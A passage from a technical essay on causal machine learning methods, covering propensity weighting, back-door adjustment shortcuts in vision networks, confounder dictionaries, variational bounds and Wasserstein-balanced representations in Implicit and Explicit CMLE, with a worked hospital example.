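Jung and colleagues' training procedure is also designed to limit the noise. It first fits a smoother set of weights, penalized for size and kept close to the estimated weights, and then trains the predictor with the smoother weights. The procedure is based on an error bound with two competing terms, one for the distance between the two sets of weights and one for the average squared weighted loss. They prove that the excess risk shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4) for n records, provided the class of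 weight functions contains the correct one. At that rate, halving the excess risk takes sixteen times as much data. The proof applies to joint training of the weights and the predictor, but the practical version fits them separately because joint training proved difficult.

The general-purpose alternative to weighting estimates each conditional probability in the causal formula and plugs in the estimates. In simulations with 15 binary covariates, the weighted estimators were clearly more accurate than this plug-in method on two graphs and about as accurate on a third. The plug-in method's running time rose steeply as the number of covariates increased towards 20, because it has to sum over their combinations, while weighting scaled well.

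In their published reviews of *Learning Causal Effects via Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020), NeurIPS reviewers expressed considerable doubts about this evidence. One called the example graphs unrealistic for practical machine learning and asked for tests on larger ones. Others wanted comparisons with more established methods, and one noted that earlier work had already used low-variance weights. Two reviewers raised their scores after the authors replied, and the meta-reviewer judged the theory strong but said the paper needed much clearer writing.

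Jung and colleagues answer some of these points in the published paper. They knew of no other applicable estimator for two of the three graphs, and their method reduces to standard weighted regression where ignorability holds. They also prove that the running time grows polynomially with the number of variables, which settles the question of speed on large graphs. Accuracy on large graphs is still an open question because it depends on how well one can estimate a growing number of conditional probabilities. The theorem adds no new weights for CMLE, which assumes ignorability, but it would be useful for a dataset with unrecorded confounders and a graph that still identified the effect.

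### Adding a penalty to the weights

The propensities are much easier to estimate when the confounder has only a few values. In *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar and colleagues consider a classifier for a binary label y, such as cow or penguin. Each training image also has a binary auxiliary label v, such as a grass or snow background, which is not available at test time. Both y and v affect the image, and they are correlated for reasons outside the model, but neither causes the other.

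The unconfounded distribution keeps the overall frequencies of animals and backgrounds and makes the two independent. Its weights are

u(y, v) = p(y) p(v) / p(y, v)

which requires only a count of the four combinations. If half the photographs show cows, and 90% of cows are on grass and 90% of penguins on snow, the usual combinations have weight 0.25/0.45 = 0.56 and the unusual ones 0.25/0.05 = 5, as in the hospital. The ratio equals p(y)/p(y | v), the same form as the weights in the HIV example. It differs from 1/(m p(t | x)) only in keeping the observed frequencies of the labels instead of making them equal.

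Makar and colleagues assume that the label affects the image only through certain features, such as a cow's shape and colouring, and that a function of the image can recover those features completely. Once these features are known, the rest of the image depends only on the background, which carries no information about the animal in the unconfounded distribution. The best predictor for that distribution therefore uses only the animal's features. Its risk stays the same under any other correlation between animals and backgrounds, as long as the overall frequency of each animal does not change. The assumption of complete recovery rules out the counterexample of Puli and colleagues, in which every feature mixed the label with the nuisance and noise.

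With enough data, the weights alone would lead to this predictor. To reduce the noise in smaller samples, the method adds a penalty on the difference between the network's internal representations φ of images with the two backgrounds:

Σᵢ uᵢ ℓᵢ + α · MMD²(φ given v = 0, φ given v = 1)

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is an integral probability metric. It is the largest difference between the two groups in the average value of any function from a chosen family. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty, and the weights are also used in computing the MMD.

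Without the weights, the penalty would push the network to discard some information about cows, because a representation that recognises cows perfectly detects one in 90% of the grass photographs and 10% of the snow ones. In the weighted data, half the photographs on either background show cows, so the same representation incurs no penalty. Makar and colleagues prove that the penalty never excludes the best predictor in the weighted data. They also show that if the discrepancy is at most τ and the representation determines the label, changing the correlation between label and background raises the risk by less than 2τ.

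A small discrepancy on the training images may not carry over to new images. To choose α, the researchers therefore discard any model whose discrepancy on held-out images differs significantly from zero, then compare the predictive performance of the rest. All of this requires background labels and data that include every combination of animal and background. Reweighting cannot make up for a missing combination, such as cows on snow.

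### Averaging over strata inside a network

Back-door adjustment avoids inverse propensities altogether. Suppose a network receives an image and a stratum c of the confounder, and produces a score (logit) sₖ(c) for each class k. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and adjustment averages the probabilities over the strata:

P(k | do(image)) = Σ꜀ P(c) · exp(sₖ(c)) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ(c))

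With hundreds of strata, the network has to run part of its computation hundreds of times per image. Many vision systems avoid this cost by averaging the logits and applying the softmax once:

P(k | do(image)) ≈ exp(Σ꜀ P(c) sₖ(c)) / Σⱼ exp(Σ꜀ P(c) sⱼ(c))

*Causal Intervention for Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2020) derives the shortcut step by step. It first replaces the ordinary average of the probabilities with their weighted geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one, which is why the shortcut is called the normalised weighted geometric mean (NWGM). Only this replacement is approximate. A weighted product of exponentials is the exponential of a weighted sum, so the average can then be taken over the logits.

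As a second step, the system often averages the confounder's features before they enter the classifier. *Deconfounded Image Captioning* points out that this step is exact if the classifier's last layer is linear. *Interventional Few-Shot Learning* notes that it is generally another approximation if the classifier is based on cosine similarity.

The first step can introduce a large error. For strata that are equally common:

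| Probability of the class in each stratum | Average of the probabilities | Result from averaged logits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.99, 0.5 | 0.745 | 0.91 |
| 0.99, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.65 |

The shortcut works well when the strata nearly agree. When they disagree, the stratum with the most extreme prediction has too much influence on the result, because logits grow without limit in magnitude as a probability approaches 0 or 1. In the last row, this changes the predicted class. The approximation is therefore worst when the strata disagree strongly, which is also when adjustment is most needed.

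The shortcut has been used in causal models of vision and language since at least 2019, when *Two Causal Principles for Improving Visual Dialog* applied it to a system that answers a series of questions about an image, and it remains common. *CouCE* (2026), which trains networks to place similar images close together, defends the shortcut by arguing that the similarity score is approximately linear in the confounder's features. Linearity supports the second step but not the first, because any function of a two-valued confounder is linear, and the table shows an error of more than 16 points in such a case. Normalising the stored features, which *CouCE* also does, may help more, because it limits how far the scores can spread.

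Yang, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer*, use front-door adjustment to remove the influence of pre-training data from a fine-tuned image classifier. They acknowledge that the approximation leaves some confounding in place, and add a penalty on the information shared by the classifier's input and the original features. Their complete method improved on earlier fine-tuning methods by up to 4.76%, but it also includes a separate loss for rare features, so we cannot tell from that figure how much of the confounding the penalty removed.

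### What a confounder dictionary contains

Adjustment also needs a list of strata and their frequencies. Systems of this kind often store one vector per stratum in a "confounder dictionary". These vectors usually come from the network itself rather than from a record of the confounder, despite the name.

*Debiased Multimodal Understanding for Human Language Sequences* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) treats the speaker as a confounder in models that judge sentiment from video, sound and text. In one of its examples, three people in the training data habitually say "but" and "just" when they express something negative, and a model then misjudges a fourth person who uses the same words differently. The method uses a dictionary with one entry per training speaker. Each entry is the average of the feature vectors that a small network extracts from that speaker's clips, recomputed after every pass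 through the data. The network is trained to produce vectors from which one classifier can identify the speaker but another cannot tell the sentiment.

The strata are speakers whose identities the dataset records, although the paper calls them unobserved confounders. It is less clear that the dictionary entries are what back-door adjustment needs, because they summarise the clips and so contain whatever distinguishes one speaker's recordings from another's, possibly including the microphone and lighting. The second objective is also odd, because a confounder has to be related to the outcome. If some speakers are negative more often than others, that tendency is part of the confounding, but the objective tends to remove it from the dictionary.

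*Robust Egocentric Referring Video Object Segmentation via Dual-Modal Causal Intervention* (2025) presents a model that takes first-person video and a sentence and finds the object the sentence describes. The model averages the vectors in its confounder dictionary, weighting each by its frequency in the training set. This average is the same for every input, so if a linear layer adds it to the scores, the adjustment is just a constant that a bias term could have learned.

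Xu and colleagues avoid the constant by multiplying each entry's frequency by an attention weight that depends on how well the entry matches the current clip. The attention weights sum to one over the speakers, so in effect the system favours speakers who resemble the current one, even though the method can be read as a model of how speaker and content interact, with the frequencies still making the adjustment. Favouring similar speakers is close to weighting by p(speaker | clip), the observational weighting that adjustment is supposed to replace.

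On MOSI, a standard set of sentiment videos, adding the module improved five existing models by 0.4 to 1.5 percentage points. Gains of this size could come from the causal adjustment, but they could also come from the extra parameters or from giving the network the speaker's identity during training. One could test the causal explanation on data with a known confounder by comparing the network's average with the exact sum over strata.

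### A variational bound for back-door adjustment

If the confounder is itself an image, listing its strata is hopeless. One could draw random values of x from p(x) and average p(y | x, t) over them, but almost none of the draws would be compatible with a given outcome. For a chest scan taken after treatment, nearly every randomly chosen earlier scan belongs to a different body. Israel, Grover and Van den Broeck (2023), in *High Dimensional Causal Inference with Variational Backdoor Adjustment*, use a third distribution q(x | t, y), the encoder, to propose plausible values. For any q that covers the relevant values of x,

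log p(y | do(t)) = log Σₓ q(x | t, y) · p(x) p(y | x, t) / q(x | t, y)

≥ E_q[log p(x) + log p(y | x, t) − log q(x | t, y)]

The first line multiplies and divides by q. The second uses Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The gap between the two sides is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the intervened model's distribution of x given t and y, which is proportional to p(x) p(y | x, t).

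A poor encoder only loosens the bound, but if the model of p(x) or p(y | x, t) is wrong, the expression bounds the wrong quantity and may exceed the true value. Israel and colleagues therefore fit these two models to the recorded data by maximum likelihood, freeze them, and then adjust only the encoder to tighten the bound.

The last step is necessary because an encoder fitted to the records approximates the observational distribution of x given t and y, which has an extra factor p(t | x). In the hospital example, suppose recovery depended on neither age nor treatment. Then 90% of recovered surgery patients in the records would be young, compared with 50% under the intervened model. Using the observational distribution as the encoder would lower the bound by 0.37 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

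Training all three components together can fail completely, though it looks simpler. The model of the outcome can learn to ignore x and predict p(y | t), while the encoder copies the model of p(x). The first and last terms of the bound then cancel, leaving log p(y | t). On observational data, this is on average at least as high as log p(y | do(t)), so joint training tends to favor this solution. Israel and colleagues prove that this can happen and show it in a simulation.

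The same argument applies to networks that average over a dictionary. If such a network is flexible enough and is trained only to match its averaged output to the recorded labels, its best solution is the observational p(label | image), whatever formula it uses. Adjustment requires fitting the prediction for each stratum to the records from that stratum before averaging.

Israel and colleagues measured accuracy on linear data with normally distributed noise, where the exact answer is available. With 15 dimensions, tuning the encoder reduced the average error in log p(y | do(t)) from 5.58 to 1.89 nats. On data with a much wider range of confounder values than in training, the error fell from 11.74 to 7.51 nats. The errors remain large even after tuning, since 1.89 nats corresponds to a factor of more than six in the probability density, and 7.51 nats to a factor of about 1,800.

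Their image experiments have no exact answers to compare with. In one, the confounder is a picture of a digit, the treatment is a picture of the next digit, and the outcome shows the two side by side. The adjusted model correctly gave non-consecutive pairs a higher probability than an observational model did. However, such pairs never occurred in training, so overlap fails and the result depends on the network having learned that the outcome copies its two inputs. In the other, the researchers drew artificial tumours on chest scans and simulated a doctor who treated the correct lung 60% of the time. When they varied that rate in the test data, the estimated density hardly changed, which is correct because it should not depend on how the doctor chooses.

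A related bound, the intervention bound, applies to generative models with a latent variable, one that no dataset records. Suppose a label y, an unrecorded style z and an alteration a, such as a sideways shift, together produce an image v. Images that nobody has altered are samples from the model under do(a = 0). If label and style are independent, their log-likelihood satisfies

log p(v, y | do(a = 0)) ≥ E_q[log p(v | y, z, a = 0) + log p(y) + log p(z) − log q(z | v, y)]

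by the same two steps as before. Here one can train every component together, and none has to be right in advance. The training images already come from the distribution whose likelihood the bound describes, so fitting them better moves the model in the right direction. With recorded confounders, by contrast, the training data come from the doctors' distribution and the bound describes another one.

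The intervention bound relies instead on its causal graph. This requires the unaltered images to be representative of the images one would get by preventing all alterations, which is true only if alterations have no common cause with the label or the style. If people shifted photographs of one digit more often than those of other digits, that digit would be too rare among the unaltered images, and the model would learn the wrong p(y) no matter how tight the bound became.

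## Bounding the risk by the distance between groups

Wang and colleagues train the model to minimize an upper bound on the interventional risk, without using propensity weights or adjustment. To form the bound, they replace the part of the risk that the records lack with a larger quantity that they can estimate from the records. A low value of the bound guarantees a low interventional risk. Their first bound, which leads to Implicit CMLE, uses the distance between groups of inputs that received different conditions.

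If the hospital's drug patients are much like its surgery patients, the model's average loss for surgery should be about the same on the two groups. If the groups differ, the losses may differ too, by an amount that depends on how quickly the loss changes from one kind of patient to another.

### From a missing loss to a distance

The interventional risk combines the factual losses F(t) with the counterfactual losses C(t), whose outcomes are missing. Because p(T = t) and p(T ≠ t) sum to one, we can rewrite it as

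R = (1/m) Σₜ [F(t) + p(T ≠ t) · (C(t) − F(t))]

This leaves only the difference to bound. Writing both losses as averages over x gives

C(t) − F(t) = Σₓ L(x, t) · [p(x | T ≠ t) − p(x | T = t)]

with an integral instead of the sum for continuous inputs. The two losses are averages of one function, L(·, t), under two distributions. This step relies on ignorability, without which the loss for patients with the same x could differ between the two groups.

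The hospital has samples from both distributions of x, since it records everyone's age. Suppose that L(·, t), divided by some constant B, belongs to a family G of functions. The difference then cannot exceed B times the largest difference that any function in G shows between the two groups. That largest difference is an integral probability metric (IPM):

IPM(p, q) = sup over g in G of |Σₓ g(x) · (p(x) − q(x))|

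Wang and colleagues choose the 1-Lipschitz functions, whose values at any two inputs differ by no more than the distance between those inputs. B is then the steepest slope of the loss, and the metric is the Wasserstein distance. This metric also equals the smallest average distance the members of one group would have to move for the group to match the other, and it can be computed using this second description.

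Distances between raw pixels or words mean little, so they measure the distance between representations Φ(x) computed by the network. They assume that Φ is invertible, with inverse Ψ. The loss is then a function of the representation r, namely L(Ψ(r), t), and a change of variables carries the whole argument over to the new space. Theorem 1 of the CMLE paper follows, up to the constant factor 1/m:

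R ≤ (1/m) Σₜ [F(t) + p(T ≠ t) · B · IPM(Φ(X) given T = t, Φ(X) given T ≠ t)]

B now depends on Φ. Everything else on the right can come from the records.

### The bound for the hospital

Take the hospital where doctors follow their preference 90% of the time, and represent young patients by 0 and old ones by 1. Surgery patients are 90% young and drug patients 10% young, so making the groups match means moving 80% of one group by a distance of 1. The Wasserstein distance is 0.8. The model's loss for surgery is 0.2 at 0 and 1.0 at 1, so its slope is also 0.8, and the same holds for the drug with the direction reversed. Each treatment has a factual loss of 0.28, and the bound is

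0.28 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.60

This is exactly the interventional risk from before. If we did not know the slope and assumed B = 2 to be safe, the bound would be 1.08. It would still be valid, but most of it would come from our cautious choice of B.

Even with the right slope, the bound can be loose, because the metric ignores the direction of the difference. Suppose the two losses were swapped, so that the model predicted the rare pairings well and the common ones badly. Its interventional risk would still be 0.60, but the factual losses would be 0.92 and the bound 1.24. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a model, because it concentrates on the common pairings.

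### The two-treatment original

The argument comes from Shalit, Johansson and Sontag's *Estimating individual treatment effect* (2016), the preprint of the method that CMLE adapts. With two treatments, they describe the counterfactual loss as the model's loss in a "topsy-turvy" world where doctors prescribe the opposite of what they actually chose. They bound this loss in the same way, by the factual losses plus B times an IPM between treated and untreated patients.

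Their main theorem concerns the error in the estimated effect of treatment on an individual. That error is the difference between two prediction errors, one for each treatment, and the square of a difference is at most twice the sum of the squares. Averaging over all patients then brings in the factual and counterfactual losses, and with squared loss the result is

average squared error of the effect ≤ 2 · [F(1) + F(0) + B · IPM − 2σ²]

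The last term removes random variation in the outcomes, which adds to the losses but not to the error in the estimated effect. In a randomised trial the IPM is zero, so the remaining problem is the ordinary one of learning two functions from samples.

CMLE needs only the first half of this argument. With two conditions, its bound is F(1) + F(0) + B · IPM, up to the constant factor. With more conditions, Wang and colleagues compare each condition's group with all the other groups pooled. They also replace the squared loss with the negative log-probability. The proof allows any loss for which a suitable B exists, but this requirement is harder to meet with the log loss. The log loss has no upper limit, so it can be extremely steep when a model gives almost no probability to one correct caption.

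The networks also differ. Shalit and colleagues put a separate output network for each treatment on top of a shared representation, because a single treatment indicator among hundreds of features can lose its influence during training. CMLE instead marks the condition with a special token at the start of the decoder's input. This needs far fewer parameters than one decoder per condition, but it is closer to the single-indicator design that Shalit and colleagues tried to improve on.

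### The training loss of Implicit CMLE

Let nₜ be the number of training examples with condition t, out of n. Implicit CMLE minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (n / n_{tᵢ}) · loss(xᵢ, tᵢ, yᵢ) + α Σₜ (1 − nₜ/n) · Wass({Φ(xᵢ) : tᵢ = t}, {Φ(xᵢ) : tᵢ ≠ t})

The first term estimates the sum of the factual losses. Its weights make a rare condition count as much as a common one, but they depend only on t, so they are not propensity weights. In the hospital example, each treatment has half the records, so every record gets a weight of 2 and the weighting changes nothing. The weights also reduced to a constant in the language and captioning experiments, where the conditions were balanced or nearly so. In those experiments, only the Wasserstein penalty made training differ from ordinary training.

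Computing a Wasserstein distance exactly means solving a linear program, which is too slow to repeat for every batch of training examples. Both methods use an approximation developed by Marco Cuturi. In CMLE, the computation for a condition t goes as follows:

1. Compute the distance between every example with condition t and every other example in the batch, in the representation space.
2. Turn the distances into a matrix of positive numbers that are larger for closer pairs, by taking exp(−λ · distance), where λ is ten divided by the mean distance.
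3. Rescale the rows and columns in turn, ten times, so that their totals approach the weights of the individual examples. The result is an approximate transport plan, which gives the amount to move between each pair.
4. Multiply each amount by the corresponding distance and add up the products.

The gradient of this sum pulls together the pairs that the plan matches. For captions, the model trained without the penalty for the first three epochs to keep training stable.

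The third step of the printed algorithm oddly weights each example with condition t by that condition's frequency, and every other example by one minus that frequency, without dividing by the sizes of the groups. With three equally common conditions, the examples without condition t then have four times the total weight of those with it, so no plan can satisfy both sets of totals. The released code may do this differently.

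The Wasserstein term in the training loss is a biased estimate of the true distance, although Wang and colleagues call the loss an unbiased estimate of the bound. Suppose the hospital assigned treatments at random, so the true distance was zero, and a batch contained one surgery patient and one drug patient. Half the time one would be young and the other old, so the measured distance would average 0.5. Larger batches reduce this bias, but slowly when the representation has hundreds of dimensions, and the experiments used batches of 100 to 128. Part of the penalty therefore pulls all representations towards each other, whether or not the groups differ. Shalit and colleagues claim only that the estimate is consistent, meaning it converges to the true distance as the sample grows.

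### Choosing α

B is unknown, so the training loss uses a coefficient α in its place. The loss is an upper bound on the risk only if α is at least as large as B. Wang and colleagues used α = 0.01 for simulated data, 0.003 for language and 0.0002 for captions. In the hospital example, where young and old patients are at a distance of 1, α = 0.01 would give a loss of 0.284, but the true risk is 0.60. With values this small, the distance term seems to act more as a light regulariser than as a guarantee, though the values alone don't prove that the bound failed in the experiments, because the right α depends on the scale of the representation.

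Choosing α from data is also hard, because accuracy on held-out records from the same doctors tends to favour a small penalty. Shalit and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 1,000. On one of their datasets, they compared these values by pairing each patient with the most similar patient who had the other treatment, and using that patient's outcome in place of the missing one. This works only when similar patients with different treatments exist. They list the choice of α among the important open questions.

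### The scale of the representation

Suppose the network shrinks its representation tenfold, so that young patients are at 0 and old ones at 0.1. The next layer can undo this by multiplying its weights by ten, so the model's predictions do not change. The Wasserstein distance falls from 0.8 to 0.08. The loss still rises from 0.2 to 1.0, but over an interval a tenth as long, so B increases from 0.8 to 8 and the product of B and the Wasserstein distance stays at 0.64. But the training loss weights the distance by α, which stays fixed, so the penalty falls to a tenth of its earlier value while the gap between factual and counterfactual loss does not change.

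Shalit and colleagues noticed this problem. They prove that the Wasserstein distance scales with the representation, and they normalise Φ during training, either by projecting it to a fixed length or by batch normalisation with a fixed scale. Wang and colleagues' loss for Implicit CMLE has no such constraint. Layer normalisation, which transformers usually contain, limits the problem, but it usually includes a learned gain that can shrink the output again.

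Fixing the overall scale does not stop the network from shrinking some directions more than others. For a normalised representation, the constant that Shalit and colleagues derive for the Wasserstein distance is proportional to

M · ρ(Φ) + b

where M bounds the total loss over possible outcomes, b measures how steep the output network is, and ρ(Φ) is the largest ratio between the most and the least that Φ stretches space around any point. The smallest possible ρ is 1, and for smooth representations only rotations and reflections reach it. Those leave all distances between patients unchanged, and so the distance between the groups as well. Reducing that distance without losing information therefore requires an uneven representation, and this raises the constant.

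Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on which features the network shrinks. If it shrinks age by a factor of ten, the loss becomes ten times steeper in that direction and nothing improves. But suppose the hospital's surgeons work mainly on weekdays. The day of arrival then differs between the two groups of patients, but it has no effect on recovery. A network that shrinks this feature brings the groups closer together without necessarily making the loss steeper, although the worst-case formula still includes a penalty for the uneven stretching. The bound is most useful in data with many features like this.

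### The invertibility assumption

The theorem requires that no two inputs share a representation. Using only invertible activation functions in a neural network does not guarantee this, although Wang and colleagues say it does. A linear map from 100 numbers to 50 must send many different inputs to the same output, whatever function follows it. Even a layer that keeps the number of dimensions can lose information if its weight matrix is singular.

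CMLE's inputs are mostly sentences. There are countably many of these, so a network can easily give each its own point, even in a small space. The theorem then holds in the strict sense, but its bound could be useless, because two sentences that differ by the word "not" may have nearly identical representations and very different losses, which would make B very large. The theorem is better suited to one of the datasets used by Shalit and colleagues, which described each child and mother by 25 features. Their network had layers of 200 units with an invertible activation, so it had enough room to keep all the information.

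The bound can fail when two kinds of patients share a representation. In the hospital example, recovery rates for young and old patients are 80% and 40% after surgery, and 90% and 50% after the drug. Suppose the network discards age, so that every patient has the same representation. Nine in ten surgery patients are young, so the model predicts 76% recovery after surgery, compared with 54% after the drug. The distance between the groups is zero, so the upper bound reduces to the average factual loss, 0.62, but the interventional risk is 0.70. The model also predicts a recovery rate 22 points higher for surgery, although the drug is 10 points better for both young and old patients.

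The change of variables fails in this case because the loss no longer depends only on the representation. Among patients with the same representation, the mix of ages differs between the two groups, and so does the average loss.

More generally, a perfectly balanced representation cannot correct for confounding. If Φ(X) has the same distribution under every treatment, then averaging a correct model's predictions over the population gives

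Σᵣ p(r) p(y | t, r) = Σᵣ p(r | t) p(y | t, r) = p(y | t)

which is the raw recovery rate among those who received the treatment, confounding included. If the representation is invertible, this does no harm, since perfect balance is then possible only when there was no confounding to begin with. Otherwise, the better the penalty succeeds, the closer the model's average predictions come to those raw rates. The factual loss works against this by rewarding the network for keeping age, so a small α may do little damage.

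### Evidence on balanced representations

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, study the same issue in domain adaptation, where a model learns from labelled data in one domain (the source) and makes predictions in another (the target). For surgery, the patients who had the operation are the source and those who did not are the target.

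Their simplest counterexample has two features between −1 and 1, and a label that depends only on the sign of the second. The two features always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. A representation that keeps only the second feature predicts perfectly in both domains. One that keeps only the first also predicts perfectly in the source, because the first feature's sign determines the second's, but it is wrong on every target example. Each representation has the same distribution in both domains, so the sum of training loss and distance is zero for both, and the available data provide no basis for choosing between them.

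Strong ignorability rules out this example because it has no overlap. The hospital that discards age has overlap but still fails, though less completely. The general reason, according to Johansson and colleagues, is that the relation between the representation and the label is guaranteed to be the same in both domains only if the representation is invertible.

They also tested a method that adds a penalty during training so that a second network cannot tell the domains apart from the representation. The source was the standard set of handwritten digits, and the target was the same set with some of the ten digits removed. Ordinary training should have done well, because every kind of target image also occurred in the source. The models trained with the penalty did steadily worse as more digits were removed from the target. When the target consisted of digits printed over colour photographs,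 the penalty helped when few digits were missing, but did no better than ordinary training once many were.

However, lost information does not seem to explain these failures. When the researchers kept the penalised representation and fitted a new classifier to labelled target images, it did almost as well as a model trained fully on the target, so the digits were still distinguishable. The penalty had apparently aligned some target images with the wrong source digits, because it pushed the two domains towards equal distributions even though they contained different proportions of each digit. The same could happen with patients if one group contained a higher proportion of severe cases.

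However, Shalit and colleagues found that adding the Wasserstein penalty reduced the error in estimated individual effects from 0.95 to 0.76 on a partly simulated benchmark. Small penalties can evidently help in finite samples, even if perfect balance would be harmful.

### Other ways to measure the distance

The Wasserstein distance is one choice of metric. Shalit and colleagues explain that a smaller family G gives a tighter bound. The smallest useful family would contain just the model's own loss functions, but evaluating the metric would then require the missing outcomes. Shalit and colleagues also use the maximum mean discrepancy, which in its linear form depends only on the distance between the average representations of the two groups. The linear form is fast to compute, but it ignores any difference in spread. For example, if surgery patients were all middle-aged and drug patients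 were half young and half old, the measured distance in age could be zero.

A distance that ignores geometry avoids the problem of scale. If the loss always lies between 0 and M, the difference between counterfactual and factual loss is at most M times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two groups' probabilities for any set of inputs. For the hospital this distance is 0.8, and it stays the same if the representation is multiplied by a tenth or transformed in any other invertible way. If Φ is invertible, as the theorem assumes, training therefore cannot reduce the distance, and the penalty is constant. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which several methods reduce by training a second network to guess the treatment, has the same property, so either penalty can fall only if Φ discards information.

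An older bound from domain adaptation avoids the assumption of invertibility by adding a term for it:

target error ≤ source error + d + λ

Here d is the largest change between domains in how often two classifiers from the chosen class disagree. The term λ is the lowest combined error that a single classifier in the class can reach on both domains. Johansson and colleagues prove that restricting a model to a representation can only lower d and can only raise λ. Training methods reduce the source error and d, which are both measurable, but λ may grow unnoticed.

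Their own bound requires the source and target distributions to overlap, not to be equal. It reweights the source examples where the source is dense enough, and adds a penalty only where the target has patients and the source has almost none. For the hospital, where every pairing of age and treatment occurs in at least 5% of the records, the penalty can be zero without any balancing. A third term measures how much more the information discarded by the representation matters in the target than in the source. This term is zero if the representation is invertible, and otherwise can't be observed.

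The theorem of Shalit and colleagues applies only to invertible representations, but, as Johansson and colleagues point out, these cannot create overlap that the original inputs lacked. Only a representation that discards information can do that.

### Proposed repairs

Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation*, work out which information a network can safely discard. They divide the recorded features into four kinds. The network can safely drop noise and features that affect only the treatment, such as the day of arrival. Dropping a feature that affects only the outcome makes the estimates less specific to each patient, since they average over patients with different effects, but does not bias them. Dropping a confounder does bias them, and collecting more data on the same representation cannot correct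 the bias. They call this representation-induced confounding bias, and it can arise because the representation has too few dimensions or because the balancing penalty is too strong.

A direct fix is to train the network so that it can reconstruct the input from its representation. Johansson and colleagues suggest this because they expect, under suitable smoothness assumptions, that nearly invertible representations lose little important information. Of the 19 methods that Melnychuk and colleagues list, only two encourage invertibility, one with a reconstruction loss and the other by preserving similarities between neighbouring patients. However, a reconstruction loss also makes the network keep features that it would be better to drop, such as the day of arrival.

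Another repair combines balancing with weights. *Generalization Bounds and Representation Learning for Estimation of Potential Outcomes* (Johansson, Shalit and colleagues, 2020) extends the 2016 bound to weighted groups. In the hospital, inverse propensity weights make each treatment group half young and half old, so the distance between the weighted groups is zero and the network can keep age. The weighted penalty of Makar and colleagues works the same way. The 2020 paper gives conditions under which its estimates converge to the true effects, which the unweighted method could not guarantee.

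Weighting reintroduces the variance that the bound was meant to avoid. The 2020 method therefore learns the weights together with the representation, so they need not equal the inverse propensities. Small weights keep the variance low, and the distance penalty accounts for the remaining imbalance. For CMLE, this would mean replacing the factor n/nₜ, which is the same for every input with condition t, with a weight that also depends on x.

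Melnychuk and colleagues leave the trained representation as it is and estimate how large its bias could be. They compare the propensity given the full input with that given only the representation. If the two are close for a patient, the information the representation discarded had little to do with the choice of treatment and can have caused little confounding. If they differ, the method uses the difference to calculate lower and upper limits on that patient's treatment effect. Analyses of unrecorded confounders use similar limits but need an expert to guess how strong the confounding is, whereas this method can estimate it because the confounders are in the records.

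In the experiments, decision rules that used these limits to defer doubtful cases made fewer errors than rules based on the original estimates, though any rule that can decline the hardest cases should do somewhat better. The method also needs an estimate of p(t | x) for the full input. This is feasible for a table of medical features, but Implicit CMLE was designed to avoid making that estimate for sentences and images.

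## Bounding the risk with generated outcomes

The records contain no outcomes for conditions an input did not receive, but a model that predicts outcomes can generate them. Explicit CMLE, the second method of Wang and colleagues, does this during training. The correct outcomes are unknown, so the method uses a classifier to check whether each generated outcome fits its condition. The classifier predicts the condition from the input and the generated outcome, and the training loss increases if it gives a low probability to the condition the generator used.

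Wang and colleagues call the generated records counterfactual examples. They define (x, t, y) as a counterfactual example if y is a sample from p(Yₜ | X = x), the triple is not in the training data, and the data contain x with some other condition. Suppose an inference dataset contains the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" with the entailed hypothesis "There are animals outdoors". Then "The pets are sitting on a couch", labelled as a contradiction, would be a counterfactual example, even if the dataset already had a different contradiction of the same premise.

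The definition requires y to come from the true distribution of outcomes, but in practice y comes from the model that is still being trained, and this difference matters.

### The training loss

Let q(y | x, t) be the generator's probability for an outcome and c(t | x, y) the classifier's probability for a condition. Explicit CMLE minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ [−log q(yᵢ | xᵢ, tᵢ) − α log c(kᵢ | xᵢ, ŷᵢ)]

For each training example, the computation goes as follows:

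1. Compute the ordinary loss on the recorded outcome yᵢ.
2. Draw another condition kᵢ uniformly from the m − 1 conditions that differ from tᵢ.
3. Let the generator produce an outcome ŷᵢ for xᵢ under kᵢ.
4. Add α times the classifier's loss for kᵢ, given xᵢ and ŷᵢ.

If the condition drawn for the dog premise is "contradiction" and the generator produces "There are animals outdoors", a good classifier gives "contradiction" a low probability, so the penalty is large.

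Wang and colleagues first fit the classifier to the recorded data by maximum likelihood, then train only the generator. They reason that a condition with a few possible values is much easier to predict than a sentence. The method needs no human-written counterfactual data.

The first part of the loss is ordinary maximum likelihood, without the weights n/nₜ used in Implicit CMLE, so the penalty is the only difference from ordinary training. The penalty makes training slower. The method generates only one outcome per example to limit the extra computation, but the captioning model still took about 80 hours to train on two GPUs, compared with about 40 hours on one GPU for Implicit CMLE.

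### Gradients through a sampled outcome

The penalty depends on the generator's parameters only through the sampled outcome. When that outcome is text, we cannot differentiate it directly, because a small change in the parameters either leaves a sampled word unchanged or replaces it with another.

Wang and colleagues use a method called Gumbel-Softmax. Suppose the generator gives word i of the vocabulary probability πᵢ. If we add independent noise gᵢ from a Gumbel distribution to each log πᵢ and pick the word with the largest total, we get an exact sample from the generator. Gumbel-Softmax replaces the picking with a softmax:

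zᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The result is a blend of words that varies smoothly with the parameters. Lowering the temperature τ brings the blend closer to a single word. For example, if two words have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and noise values 0.2 and 0.9, the blend is 54% the first word and 46% the second at τ = 1, and 81% and 19% at τ = 0.1. The drawback is that the classifier has to score blends, although it was trained only on whole words.

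REINFORCE, an older method from reinforcement learning, keeps the words whole. It relies on the identity

∇E[J(ŷ)] = E[J(ŷ) ∇log q(ŷ | x, k)]

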